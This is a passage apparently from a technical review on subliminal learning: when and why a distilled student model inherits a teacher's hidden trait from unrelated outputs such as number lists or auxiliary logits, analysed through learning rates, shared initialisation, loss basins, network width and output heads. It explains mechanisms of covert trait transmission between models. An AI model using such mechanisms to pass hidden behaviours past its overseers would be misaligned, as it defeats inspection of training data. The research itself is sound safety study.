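The catapult moves the student far from where it started. In this model, the combined squared length of u and v is nλ, so the length of the weight vector falls from about 45 to 11, and the student must have moved at least 33 units. A teacher could have changed its output from 1 to 0 by moving only about 0.7 units. The catapulted student matches that teacher's output, but its weights end more than 30 units from the teacher's, so the first-order argument gives no reason to expect it to acquire the teacher's other traits.

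Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same phases in deep networks trained with squared error. With ReLU activations, the upper limit on the learning rate was about 12/λ rather than 4/λ, and test accuracy was often best in the catapult phase. They expect the catapult to happen within about the first 100 steps, which would be early in a typical imitation run.

A learning rate that is safe at the start can also become unsafe later. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For squared error and a small output gap, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of J^T J. The sharpness tended to rise during training until it reached 2/η and then stayed near that value, while the loss fluctuated but fell in the long run. In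 one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one. With the common setting of 0.9, its standard form raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 3.8/η.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains that training does not diverge in this regime because oscillation along the sharpest direction reduces the sharpness. When only one direction is unstable, the process resembles a series of catapults. The paper also derives an equation for the average path through the oscillations. This path differs from the one that very small steps would follow, so a student in this regime would deviate from the small-step path even on average.

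It is unclear how much of this applies to imitation. Both studies of the edge of stability used the full dataset at every step, but students usually train on small batches, and sharpness does not settle at a fixed value when they do. A student that copies a nearby teacher also starts with a small loss, so it may finish training before the sharpness rises much.

No published experiment appears to have measured transfer above the stability limit. Studies of subliminal learning vary the learning rate without reporting the largest eigenvalue, so readers cannot tell whether the rates they used were above the limit. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 3, which is large but still stable if the largest eigenvalue is below two thirds. They also found that preferences for some animals transfer only within a narrow range of rates, and that the best rate falls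 as LoRA rank grows.

The learning rate may also explain why results with plain SGD conflict. Plain SGD transferred no trait in Blank and colleagues' experiments. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) did get transfer with it in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, but only at a much higher learning rate than Adam needed.

### Noise in the shared weights

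*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that random noise in the weights strengthened transfer, which is surprising if small differences in weights matter so much. The experimenters added Gaussian noise to the weight matrices of two language models. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each matrix's own standard deviation for Gemma 2B and 15% for Llama 3.1 8B. They left Llama's attention weights unchanged because the model needed them intact to follow instructions. Over ten random seeds, the noise made the student's shift in animal preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The paper's conference abstract gives 2.7 and 1.8, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

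The teacher and student started from the same noisy copy of the model, so the experiment changed their shared start without increasing the distance between them. A prompted teacher's displacement also remained zero. The result is therefore compatible with the first-order argument, which holds for any shared start.

The experimenters conclude that accidental connections in the weights link the animal to the numbers, rather than learned associations such as the one between cats and nine lives. In the kernel, noise may add random overlap between the gradients of number tokens and those of animal names. But they tested only one noise level per model, the strongest at which the model still followed instructions. Noise might also make a model's number lists more sensitive to its prompt, which would strengthen the signal without changing how the student learns.

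Giving the teacher and student different noise would test the effect of distance directly. At Gemma's setting, the distance between the two copies would be about 14% of the length of the weight vector. The experimenters mention this variant but did not run it.

### Students that start part of the way to the teacher

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, varied the distance between student and teacher in ordinary distillation. Their networks were ResNet-20 image classifiers, and the student copied the teacher's class outputs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They set the student's starting weights to

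α × teacher's final weights + (1 − α) × random weights

With α at 0.25 or below, the student got stuck at a high imitation loss and often disagreed with the teacher. At α = 0.375, the loss dropped to its optimum and agreement rose to nearly 100%. This student still started 62.5% of the way from the teacher to the random weights, compared with 75% at α = 0.25. Such an abrupt change over a small difference in distance suggests that the student crossed a boundary.

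Stanton and colleagues also started the student from the teacher's own initial weights. It agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for a student with fresh random weights. Its hidden representations were slightly more similar to the teacher's, but its outputs were not. This is compatible with the digit experiment, where a shared start makes a large difference, because the student there never copies a class output. Stanton and colleagues' students could learn the classes directly from any start. Even with long imitation, though, a shared start does not necessarily bring a student close to the teacher's function.

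Tang and colleagues tested partly shared starts with versions of the language model Pythia-160M that had the same random initial weights but saw their pretraining data in different orders. They ran the number-list experiment with many training settings and counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
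|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |

Some transfer therefore remained when the teacher and student shared only their initial weights, but much less than when they shared the whole model. Pairs with different initial weights showed even less.

Tang and colleagues also used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned a teacher from one checkpoint and trained a student from another, for all pairs of 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000. Teachers from step 85,000 produced a larger preference in later students than in a student from step 85,000, so something besides closeness also affected transfer. Across 13 such sets of pairs, a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation, after a correction for how close the checkpoints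 were.

### Shared loss basins

A loss basin is a region of weight space with low loss where no ridge of higher loss separates any two points. Stanton and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through the teacher's weights and the student's first and last weights. The student ended in the teacher's basin when α was 0.375 and in a different basin when α was smaller.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) provides a simpler test, which measures the network's error at evenly spaced points on the straight line between two sets of weights. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. If the barrier is near zero (below two percentage points in the paper's experiments), the two networks are linearly mode connected.

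In the a·b·x network, the student at a = b = 2 and the teacher at a = 1, b = 4 both compute 4x. The output at the midpoint of the line between them is 4.5x, so the barrier is small. The line from the student to a second teacher at a = b = −2 passes through a = b = 0, where the output is zero and the error is large.

Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same weights on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error along the straight line between each pair's final weights. For a small MNIST network with about 266,000 weights, close to the size of Kitkana and Arora's, the error barely rose along the line even when the pair shared only their random initial weights. For larger image classifiers, it rose to the level of guessing. Those pairs avoided this rise only if they also shared the first 3% of training steps for ResNet-20, or the first 20% for the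 larger ResNet-50.

Transfer may therefore require teacher and student to share a basin rather than to be close together. This conjecture would explain the sudden change at α = 0.375, and it fits the contrast between the digit experiment, which works from random initial weights, and Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20, which gained nothing from them. Language-model students normally start from a fully pretrained model, well past the early phase in which Frankle and colleagues' pairs diverged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* makes the related argument that networks must start out very similar to develop the same accidental connections.

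A shared basin is not enough to ensure that the student acquires the teacher's trait. Under linearized training, the imitation loss is convex, so there is never a barrier between the student's final weights and the teacher's, yet the student can still miss the trait. Whether there is a barrier also depends on which error is measured, and a student and teacher with no barrier between them on noise images might have one on digits.

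Transfer between two checkpoints depends on which one is the teacher. Neither distance nor a barrier can explain this, since both are the same in each direction. Tang and colleagues found a strong asymmetry when students matched the teacher's full token probabilities on text the students had written. Teachers from step 2,000 of pretraining transferred their preference to students from step 8,000 or later. Almost nothing transferred in the reverse direction, although the later teachers had the stronger preference.

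No published study appears to have measured the barrier between a teacher and its subliminal student. Measuring it in the digit experiment would take only a few dozen extra evaluations per teacher-student pair, and comparing barrier, distance and accuracy across many students would test the conjecture directly.

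## Network width and feature learning

The change in the Jacobian during training depends on both the network's width and how far the weights move. In a very wide network, the outputs can change substantially even when each weight moves only a tiny amount. Training is then lazy, meaning the Jacobian barely changes and linearized training is accurate. Width has this effect only with a suitable output scale and learning rate. Greater width also weakens the link between auxiliary and class outputs that the digit experiment depends on.

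### Why wide networks can train lazily

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ v_i φ(u_i·x)

Here φ is the activation function, u_i holds the weights into neuron i, and v_i is the weight out of it. These weights all start at order 1, and the output's derivative with respect to any one of them is then of order 1/√n. Changing the output by 1 requires each neuron's weights to move by only about 1/√n, because n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. This movement changes the derivatives by a fraction of about 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000.

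The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues applies to this setting. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the theorem as holding for any fixed length of training, with a limiting kernel that depends on the number of layers but not on the particular random starting weights.

Width alone does not make training lazy, though. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/n instead of 1/√n, each derivative is of order 1/n, and every neuron's weights must move by order 1 to change the output by 1. A learning rate n times larger lets the weights move this far in a similar number of steps. The hidden representation then changes substantially at any width, and this change is called feature learning.

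The two formulas differ only in the scale of the output, by a factor of √n. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that such a scale factor can make almost any model train lazily, whatever its width, if its output starts close to zero. The factor multiplies the starting output too, and a large starting output would take large weight changes to correct. For example, the two-weight output s(ab − 1) is zero at a = b = 1. To raise it to 1 with s = 1, both weights must grow to 1.41, and the derivatives change by 41%. With s = 100, the weights grow only to 1.005, and the derivatives change by 0.5%. The learning rate must then be 10,000 times smaller to keep training stable, because the largest eigenvalue of J^T J grows with s².

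With Adam, widening a network at a fixed learning rate can instead move it away from the lazy regime. Adam moves even weights with tiny gradients by roughly the learning rate η, so the moves in a layer with n inputs can add up and change its output by about ηn. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) analyse a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients, and find that the learning rate must fall in proportion to 1/n to keep these changes at a constant size.

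### Separate outputs in the infinite-width limit

The student in the digit experiment learns about digits through M, the kernel between its class outputs and its auxiliary outputs. In a network with one hidden layer and the 1/√n scaling, the entry of M for one class output and one auxiliary output is

(1/n) Σ p_i q_i k_i

where p_i and q_i are the weights from neuron i to the two outputs, and k_i depends on the two input images and on the weights into that neuron. If the heads start with independent random weights averaging zero, the terms are positive as often as negative. They mostly cancel, leaving an entry of order 1/√n. The kernel between an auxiliary output and itself contains q_i² instead of p_i q_i, so nothing cancels and it stays of order 1.

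At infinite width, M is zero because training the teacher on digits does not change its auxiliary outputs, and training the student to copy auxiliary outputs does not change its class outputs. At finite width n, both effects are of order 1/√n. Their product is of order 1/n for one auxiliary output and m/n for m of them.

A projection argument gives the same fraction, about m/n. Brockers and colleagues show that when the number of auxiliary outputs, m, is much smaller than the number of hidden neurons, n, the matrix W_h^T W_h in the kernel acts, up to a constant factor, as a projection of the hidden representation onto m random dimensions. Such a projection keeps about m/n of a vector's squared length, which for 256 neurons is 1.2% with three auxiliary outputs and 3.9% with ten. They state this fraction for students whose hidden layers are initialized differently from the teacher's. Extending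 it to a shared initialization requires a separate derivation, which assumes lazy training, independent heads and a k_i that can be replaced by its average over neurons.

If it is right, greater width makes the linear theory more accurate but weakens transfer. It may also explain why the shared start matters. The limiting kernel is the same for every random start, so M consists entirely of the random remainder that disappears in the limit. A student with fresh random heads has a remainder unrelated to the teacher's, so its steps help the class outputs no more often than they harm them.

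### Small changes and classification accuracy

A small change in the class outputs can still produce high accuracy, because the classifier's answer depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the teacher's training shifted an image's hidden representation in the direction that raises the correct class output. With m auxiliary outputs and a network of width n, the student recovers about m/n of that increase. The projection also changes the other class outputs, typically by (√m)/n of the same amount. The correct output's increase is about √m times the typical change in the others, or 1.7 times for three auxiliary outputs and 3.2 times for ten. This ratio does not depend on the width.

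These changes must also outweigh the initial differences between the class outputs. With Brockers and colleagues' initialization, a rough calculation gives starting outputs of about 0.1. Their formula for a well-calibrated classifier gives a typical gap of about 3.5 between the two highest outputs when accuracy is 97%. A student that recovers 3.9% of this gap gains about 0.14, which is comparable to the starting differences. At a width of 10,000, it would gain only 0.0035, and its random starting outputs would determine nearly all its answers.

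### Width sweeps up to 128 neurons

Zhang and Chen tested widths from 4 to 128 in classifiers with one hidden layer and six auxiliary outputs. The students trained on 102,400 fixed noise images for five epochs. The ratio of student to teacher accuracy stayed close to 1 at every width except the smallest, where the teacher was weak.

At width 128, the m/n estimate predicts that about 5% of the squared length of the teacher displacement D is visible in the auxiliary outputs. Zhang and Chen calculated that 94% is visible, which corresponds to 97% of D's length. The estimate is far too low because it replaces k_i with an average, as if every noise image affected all the neurons alike. Different images activate different neurons, and together these images supplied 614,400 output gradients for a network with 102,544 weights.

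The infinite-width argument assumes that the number of images stays fixed while the number of weights grows without limit. In this experiment, softmax leaves five independent signals per image, so the weights in the hidden layer would outnumber the constraints only once its width passed about 650. Transfer could decline at smaller widths if many of the constraints are nearly redundant. Repeating the experiment with the same noise images at widths up to several thousand neurons would test this.

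Zhang and Chen tested the same range of widths in their clothing experiment, where students copy the ten digit outputs on 5,000 digit images and the trait is the trouser-sandal swap. Here transfer was low, and both transfer and the susceptibility χ fell as the network widened. They suggest that a wider classical network can partly separate the two tasks by routing them through different neurons.

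The m/n estimate correctly predicts that transfer falls as width grows. Ten digit outputs can depend on every direction in a hidden layer of four or eight neurons, but on only about 8% of the directions in a layer of 128. However, the estimate assumes that the heads are independent random matrices, and the heads in this experiment had already been trained on both tasks. The fall in χ is weaker evidence than the fall in transfer. If Zhang and Chen calculated χ from 16 images at every width, as they did in their main comparison of architectures, the 160 gradients covered a smaller share of the weights as width grew.

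The estimate cannot explain why transfer stays high in one sweep and falls in the other, since six auxiliary outputs depend on even fewer directions than ten digit outputs. The inputs probably matter more. The noise images outnumbered the digit images by about twenty to one, and their pixels vary independently. Digit images are black at the edges, where trousers and sandals often extend. A student trained only on digits therefore gets little information about how the teacher changed the weights for edge pixels.

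### The collapse at large widths

Brockers and colleagues varied the size d of the last hidden layer from 1 to about 10,000. The teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, with ten auxiliary outputs. As d increased, the teacher's accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. The student's accuracy also rose at first but collapsed at large d, so starting from the same weights does not guarantee transfer.

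The collapse coincided with changes in the output heads. As the width d grew, the teacher's class head rotated further from its starting direction during training. The student keeps the original class head, which then no longer suits the representation it is learning. The student's auxiliary head stayed close to its starting direction over a wide range of widths but also rotated at large d. It then maps the hidden layer to outputs differently from the teacher's auxiliary head, so matching the teacher's auxiliary outputs distorts the representation the student learns.

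To separate the two effects, Brockers and colleagues repeated the sweep with one or both heads frozen.

| Frozen head | Student accuracy at large d |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses |
| Auxiliary | Falls much more slowly, though the class head still rotates |
| Class | Still falls sharply once the auxiliary head rotates |
| Both | Falls later and less, but does not stay level |

Rotation of the auxiliary head is therefore the main cause of the collapse. Brockers and colleagues attribute the rotation to noise in the gradient. If the student's auxiliary head moves away from the teacher's, imitation produces a gradient component that moves it back, with a size proportional to N, the number of noise images. The gradient also has random components in the other directions of the hidden representation, and their combined size is proportional to √(dN), where d is the layer's width. The ratio of noise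 to signal therefore grows as √(d/N), so a wider layer needs more images to keep the student's head aligned with the teacher's.

The class head also changes because, in a wide network, it can learn much of the task even if the hidden layers aren't trained. When Brockers and colleagues froze a randomly initialized teacher's hidden layers and trained only its class head, the teacher's accuracy rose with the width d. The auxiliary outputs don't reflect what the class head learns this way.

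The learning rate could account for much of the rotation. The baseline uses Adam at 0.001, and the paper does not indicate that the rate changed with width. The heads' starting weights lie within ±1/√d, which is ±0.0625 at the standard width (d = 256) and ±0.01 in the widest network (d = 10,000). Ten Adam steps in the same direction could therefore move a weight from zero to the edge of this range in the widest network, while the same move would take more than 60 steps at the standard width. Adam takes nearly full-size steps even for a weight whose gradient is mostly noise. The 1/n rule of Chen, Villar and Hayou would make the learning rate about 39 times smaller in the widest network than in the standard one. Repeating the sweep with rescaled rates would show how much of the collapse comes from width itself.

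The lazy-training derivation cannot explain the main collapse, because the heads rotate substantially and so are not training lazily. It may account for the decline that remains with both heads frozen, but it does not explain the initial rise, since a head with ten outputs can read every direction of a very small hidden layer. Brockers and colleagues suggest instead that transfer is poor at small d because the random class vectors overlap when d is close to the number of classes, and the teacher rotates them apart during training. A dip in accuracy around d = m remains unexplained. It also appeared in a task with 47 classes, so it seems to depend on the number of auxiliary outputs rather than the number of classes.

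A separate sweep varied only the width of the student's first hidden layer, from 8 to 4,096 neurons, while the student and teacher shared only the two heads. Accuracy was highest at intermediate widths. The widest students also had a much higher imitation loss, which Brockers and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the noise images. However, their standard procedure uses fresh noise in every batch, which leaves little to overfit. A learning rate too high for such a wide layer would also produce a high loss.

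### What feature learning changes

Feature learning removes the guarantee that the student moves steadily toward the teacher, but it also lets the student's weight updates leave the row space of the initial Jacobian. As the student's hidden layers change, the same auxiliary outputs can constrain weight changes that initially had no first-order effect on them.

Part of the m/n argument holds even when the features change substantially. The teacher's training never uses the auxiliary head, so the change in the teacher's hidden layers is independent of that head's random weights. For any one image, a random head with few outputs therefore still reflects only a small fraction of this change.

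Transfer doesn't require a random shared start. Madl repeated the digit experiment from a network already trained to classify clothing, whose features were no longer random. Students still learned from the auxiliary outputs, though less well than from a random start.

### Is language-model fine-tuning close to linear?

The language-model experiments that fit the linear theory well tested only small changes, either a single training step or a short added vector. Fine-tuning can move a teacher's weights much further from their initial values.

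Madl tested the first-order prediction on such teachers, using the language model Gemma-3-1B. In one condition, the teacher learned to agree with a user's factual claims whether or not they were true. The students learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on further claims, with words such as "yes" and "no" left out of the loss. This tests linearization, but it is not strictly subliminal learning because the prompts still contained claims.

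The cosine between the student's measured first step and the linear prediction was only about 0.3, and the part of the step perpendicular to the prediction had 95% of the step's length. In Madl's digit classifiers, the same cosine never fell below 0.87. The linear formula therefore describes this kind of fine-tuning poorly, at least in one model and for teachers that had acquired a strong trait.

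Full training gave a less clear result. The cosine between the student's total displacement and the teacher's rose from about 0.04 at the first step to 0.11 at the end, averaged over ten runs. When Madl removed the part of the student's displacement that lay along the teacher's, 80% to 88% of the transfer remained. Shrinking the whole displacement by the same amount preserved nearly all of the transfer. The part along the teacher's displacement therefore mattered more than its size would suggest, but most of the transfer did not depend on it. These figures do not by themselves contradict the linear theory, because the visible part P D can also lie at a wide angle to D.

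Theory gives some reason to expect feature learning when the learning rate for fine-tuning is well tuned. Chen, Villar and Hayou derive their learning rates by requiring that training change a layer's outputs by a similar amount in wider models. Their experiments confirmed the learning rate's predicted dependence on LoRA rank. A developer who tunes the learning rate for the best result would then tend to choose one at which features keep changing as the model widens. But a change that does not shrink with width may still be small enough for linearization to work, so whether it works for a particular model can only be determined by measurement.

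### Transfer in larger language models

In the infinite-width calculation, transfer weakens as width grows, but Madl found no such trend in language models. Such a trend would make larger models safer. The teachers had learned to favour one word, such as "seven" or "owl". Students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on random text, with the favoured token left out of the loss. Madl measured transfer as the probability that the student then gave to this token on neutral prompts.

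Across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, transfer tended to rise with size (rank correlation 0.86). It also rose with size across three Gemma models. In the Qwen family, transfer was already 0.79 at 0.8 billion weights and stayed level up to 4 billion. The larger models were no less susceptible to transfer, but they were deeper and more capable as well as wider, so these results do not isolate the effect of width.

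Two assumptions of the m/n estimate fail in these models. They have far more tokens than hidden dimensions, so m is larger than n. Their output heads are also trained, so the weights for related tokens are similar rather than independent. Making "six" and "eight" more likely therefore tends to make "seven" more likely too, even in a very wide model.

Madl tested the role of this similarity by making the favoured token's output weights orthogonal to those of its closest neighbours. In Pythia-410M, this edit reduced the token's probability from about 0.5 to less than 0.001, while an equally large edit against random directions had no effect. The edit also shortens the token's weight vector, which could by itself make the token less likely, but students still gave the token a probability of 0.93 after the same edit when the training loss included it. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, making the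 output weights orthogonal reduced the probability from 0.54 to less than one in a million.

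## Students that start from different weights

In Madl's experiment, transfer depended on how similar the output weights of related tokens were. Output weights may also explain how a student can acquire a trait from a teacher that started from different weights. The first-order argument does not cover this case, because such a student's first step may move it away from the teacher's weights.

Brockers and colleagues propose a second mechanism, which applies when teacher and student share an output head. Copying the teacher's outputs then makes the student reproduce part of the teacher's hidden representation, even if the student's hidden layers started from different weights than the teacher's.

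### Which parts must match

Brockers and colleagues repeated the digit experiment, giving one part of the student fresh random weights at a time and keeping the teacher's starting weights in every other part. They ran 20 seeds per condition and varied the number of auxiliary outputs.

| Part with fresh weights | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
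| First hidden layer, second hidden layer, or both | Lower, but above chance with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower, and extra auxiliary outputs do not help |
| Class head | At chance for any number of auxiliary outputs |

With ten auxiliary outputs, the hidden layers contain about 98% of the weights, and transfer still occurs when all of these start from new values. The two heads contain the other 2%, but replacing either one removes most or all of the transfer.

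Students that shared only the two heads also learned when they had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or a convolutional architecture of similar size. Their accuracy was above chance but far below the teacher's. The method also works less well on harder tasks. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, Brockers and colleagues increased the number of classes from 2 to 47 while keeping 50 auxiliary outputs. The student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's, which stayed high.

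### How the student reconstructs the representation

The teacher's training shifts the hidden representation of each digit along the class head's weights for the correct class. The auxiliary outputs are W_h g, where g is the hidden representation and W_h is the auxiliary head. A student that matches them must match the teacher's representation along the directions that W_h reads, but it can differ in every other direction. Leaving out biases, if the student also matches these outputs on digits, its class outputs are

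W_z W_h^T (W_h W_h^T)^{-1} × (teacher's auxiliary outputs) + remainder

where W_z is the class head. The matrix in front depends only on the two heads. The remainder comes from the directions that no auxiliary output reads, where training never corrects the student.

For example, suppose the hidden representation has two values, which are also the two class outputs, and the single auxiliary output is the first value plus half the second. For an image of the first class, the teacher's training has added (2, 0) to the representation, which raises the auxiliary output by 2. The student recovers only the part along (1, 0.5), which is (1.6, 0.8), and correctly favours the first class. For an image of the second class, the teacher's training has added (0, 2), but the student recovers (0.8, 0.4) and wrongly favours the first class again. A second, independent auxiliary output would let the student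 recover both values.

These students therefore need many auxiliary outputs. More noise images can make up for having few outputs when the student shares the teacher's starting weights, but here they only help the student match the same few directions more accurately. Brockers and colleagues expect the student to perform well only if it has more auxiliary outputs than classes and the number of auxiliary outputs is a reasonable fraction of the layer's width. With 50 auxiliary outputs and 256 hidden neurons, the student recovers about a fifth of the signal for each class.

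The least certain step in this argument is the inference from noise to digits, because a student that matches the auxiliary outputs on noise images is not guaranteed to match them on digits. Brockers and colleagues add the condition that the two networks be similarly expressive. A student that is too simple cannot reproduce the teacher's outputs, and one that is too flexible may match them on noise but not on digits.

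The student's class head and auxiliary head must have the same relation to each other as the teacher's, but they don't have to be identical to the teacher's. If both of the student's heads are rotated in the same way, its hidden layers can learn a representation rotated to match, and the class outputs stay the same. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that starting from the same weights works by giving both networks a common coordinate system. The results for students with freshly initialized hidden layers suggest that the heads alone can provide one.

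A class head with fresh random weights has no such relation to the auxiliary head, and Brockers and colleagues prove that it leaves average accuracy at chance. The usual ways of drawing random weights treat all classes alike, so every reordering of the head's ten rows is equally likely. For any digit, the correct class has the highest output in one tenth of these reorderings, regardless of what the hidden layers have learned.

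This holds only on average. A student that separated the ten digits perfectly would still assign the labels in a random order, and about a quarter of such orders put at least two labels in the right place. Consistent with this, Brockers and colleagues note that individual students with a random class head often exceed 20%. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether such a student has learned anything.

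### Adding noise to the auxiliary head

An auxiliary head with some random error falls between a shared head and a completely new one. Brockers and colleagues calculated how such an error changes the student's first training steps, assuming that the student's and teacher's hidden layers still start from the same weights.

The calculation is easiest to follow for one auxiliary output. Let a be the list of the teacher's head weights and a + e the student's, where the entries of e are random with standard deviation δ. To raise its output, the student moves its hidden representation along a + e, whereas the teacher's head would have moved it along a. In a wide layer, the random list e is almost perpendicular to a. The cosine between the two directions is therefore about

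1/√(1 + r²), with r = δ√n/√β

where n is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer and β is the average squared length of a row of the auxiliary head. Since √β/√n is the typical size of one head weight, r is the size of the error relative to the weights it disturbs.

Brockers and colleagues find that with many outputs, the average cosine between the student's and teacher's weight changes falls by the same factor. They treat this result as an upper bound, valid for small errors at the beginning of training. In their standard network, β is 1/3 and n is 256, so r is about 28δ. An error δ of 0.036 in each weight gives r = 1 and reduces the cosine to 71% of its original value. An error of 0.06 reduces it to 52%.

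r does not depend on the number of auxiliary outputs. Each additional output has its own error, so adding outputs makes the signal larger without making its direction more accurate. When Brockers and colleagues froze a head with δ = 0.1, more outputs and more noise images improved accuracy only to a limited extent.

Brockers and colleagues also measured the cosine after one epoch of training. It followed the predicted decline well in the first hidden layer but fell faster in the second. The formula leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from the two heads giving different outputs for the same hidden representation. They suspect that this part affects the second layer more, since that layer produces the representation directly.

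If the student's hidden layers start from the same weights as the teacher's but its auxiliary head does not, training can partly correct the mismatch between the heads. The student's hidden values are then close enough to the teacher's that fitting the head is nearly a linear regression, whose best fit lies near the teacher's head. In the experiments, the student's head ended closer to the teacher's than it started. If the hidden layers also start from different weights, the best fit no longer lies near the teacher's head, and the theory predicts no transfer.

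Imitation never trains the class head, so any error there is permanent, but small errors reduce accuracy only slightly. In the theory, the loss of accuracy grows with δ² and is smaller for networks that were more accurate to begin with.

### A different start with new heads

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, calling shared starting weights a strict prerequisite. When the teacher started from different weights than the student in their version of the digit experiment, student accuracy fell from 75.16% to 9.52%, about the level of an untrained student.

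For this condition, they say only that the teacher trained from a different initial state. They do not mention keeping the heads the same, although they specify what happens to each head in other conditions of the same comparison. The teacher and student therefore probably had different heads as well as different hidden layers. If so, an average of 10% already follows from Brockers and colleagues' proof, and the experiment cannot show whether the hidden layers need to start from the same weights.

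Repeating the condition with both heads copied from the teacher's initial weights would settle the question. Li and colleagues' network has 20 auxiliary outputs and 100 hidden neurons, about the same ratio as the 50 outputs and 256 neurons with which Brockers and colleagues did find transfer.

### Different starts in pretrained language models

The proof about random class heads does not apply to pretrained language models, because pretraining shapes the weights for every token. Two models that learn from similar text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) could develop similar relations between tokens even if they start from different random weights. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that models within a family often share such relations. They suggest that the tokens in the training data could then serve as the auxiliary outputs, and the tokens that express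 the trait could serve as the class outputs. They leave testing this idea to future work.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass between language models that start from different weights. They gave each teacher a favourite animal by fine-tuning it on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". The teachers then wrote lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 lists. The researchers measured the probability that the student would complete 50 new sentences of this kind with the teacher's animal, and compared it with the probability for a control student trained on lists from the original model.

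The comparison requires models that differ only in their initial weights. The published Pythia models include versions meant to meet this requirement, but Tang and colleagues discovered that these versions had started from the same weights. They therefore pretrained two new models from different initial weights.

They trained thousands of students with many combinations of training settings. Most of these combinations might produce no transfer, so comparing averages could miss an effect. Instead, for each pair of base models and each animal, they found the highest probability that any control student reached under any setting and counted the students that exceeded it.

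To find out how many students would exceed the bar by chance, they grouped students that had the same pair of models and the same training settings. They picked one student at random from each group to count as the control, recalculated the bar and the count, and repeated this 20,000 times. In every condition, the real count was higher than every reshuffled count. For example, when both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 of 26,879 students exceeded the bar, while 95% of the reshuffled counts were at most 586.

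The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. The medians, in percentage points, cover only the students that exceeded every control.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median rise, four animals | Median rise, dog only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 49.0 |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
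| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 5.6 |

These medians overstate typical transfer, especially in the last two rows, where they leave out more than 80% of the students. For models with different starts, the four-animal median is 1.9 points with a shared data order and 0.8 without one, but this difference mostly reflects the mix of animals. Preferences for dogs transfer most strongly, and they account for about half of the successful students in the third row but only a fifth in the fourth. For dogs alone, the median is lower with a shared data order.

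A comparison that includes every student avoids both problems. For the dog preference, average transfer was 7.8 points higher when student and teacher shared only their starting weights than when they shared only their data order. Between models with different starts, sharing the data order made no significant difference to average transfer. In Pythia, a shared start strengthens transfer even after both models have completed a full pretraining run with the data in different orders.

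The reshuffling test treats the control students as independent, but all the controls for a given teacher model learned from the same lists, so any peculiarity of those lists affects all of them. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the test indicates. The evidence for transfer is still good for most animals, but preferences for lions did not pass the test when the starting weights differed and the data order was the same.

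In OLMo-1B, a larger open model, Tang and colleagues varied the pretraining text instead of its order. Among successful students, a preference for elephants rose by a median of 9.6 points when the student and teacher had the same initial weights and pretraining text. The median rise was 2.1 points when only the initial weights matched, 3.4 when only the text matched, and 2.5 when neither did. Averaged over all students, sharing initial weights alone had no detectable benefit. With only three to six pairs of models per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Training on different text may also move two models further apart than training on the same text in a different order, leaving less of their shared start intact.

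Preferences also passed between models whose weights cannot be matched to each other. Between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, 18% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of 1.9 points. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures but similar tokenizers, 14% of students did, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

Students learn more slowly when their base model differs from the teacher's. When teacher and student shared a Pythia model, average transfer peaked after 3,750 to 12,500 steps. Transfer between different models was still rising at the last measurement, after 25,000 steps or 20 epochs. Training for that long also made the students worse at ordinary text, so developers would be unlikely to do it. Tang and colleagues kept the teacher and its number lists fixed and changed only the student. The student built on the teacher's own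 model had the stronger preference at every measurement in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons.

### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which of two models is the teacher and which is the student can change the result substantially. Tang and colleagues pretrained Pythia-160M two more times with the same nominal settings. One of the new models passed its preference strongly to the other and to the original but acquired little from either. The original acquired preferences strongly from both new models and passed on little.

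Reconstruction through the output head can make transfer depend on which model is the teacher. The teacher's head and hidden layers determine how its trait affects the copied outputs, and the relation between tokens in the student's head determines how training on those outputs affects the trait in the student. Swapping the models changes both factors. When the models start from the same weights, their heads are initially equal, and the kernel that links two outputs is the same in both directions.

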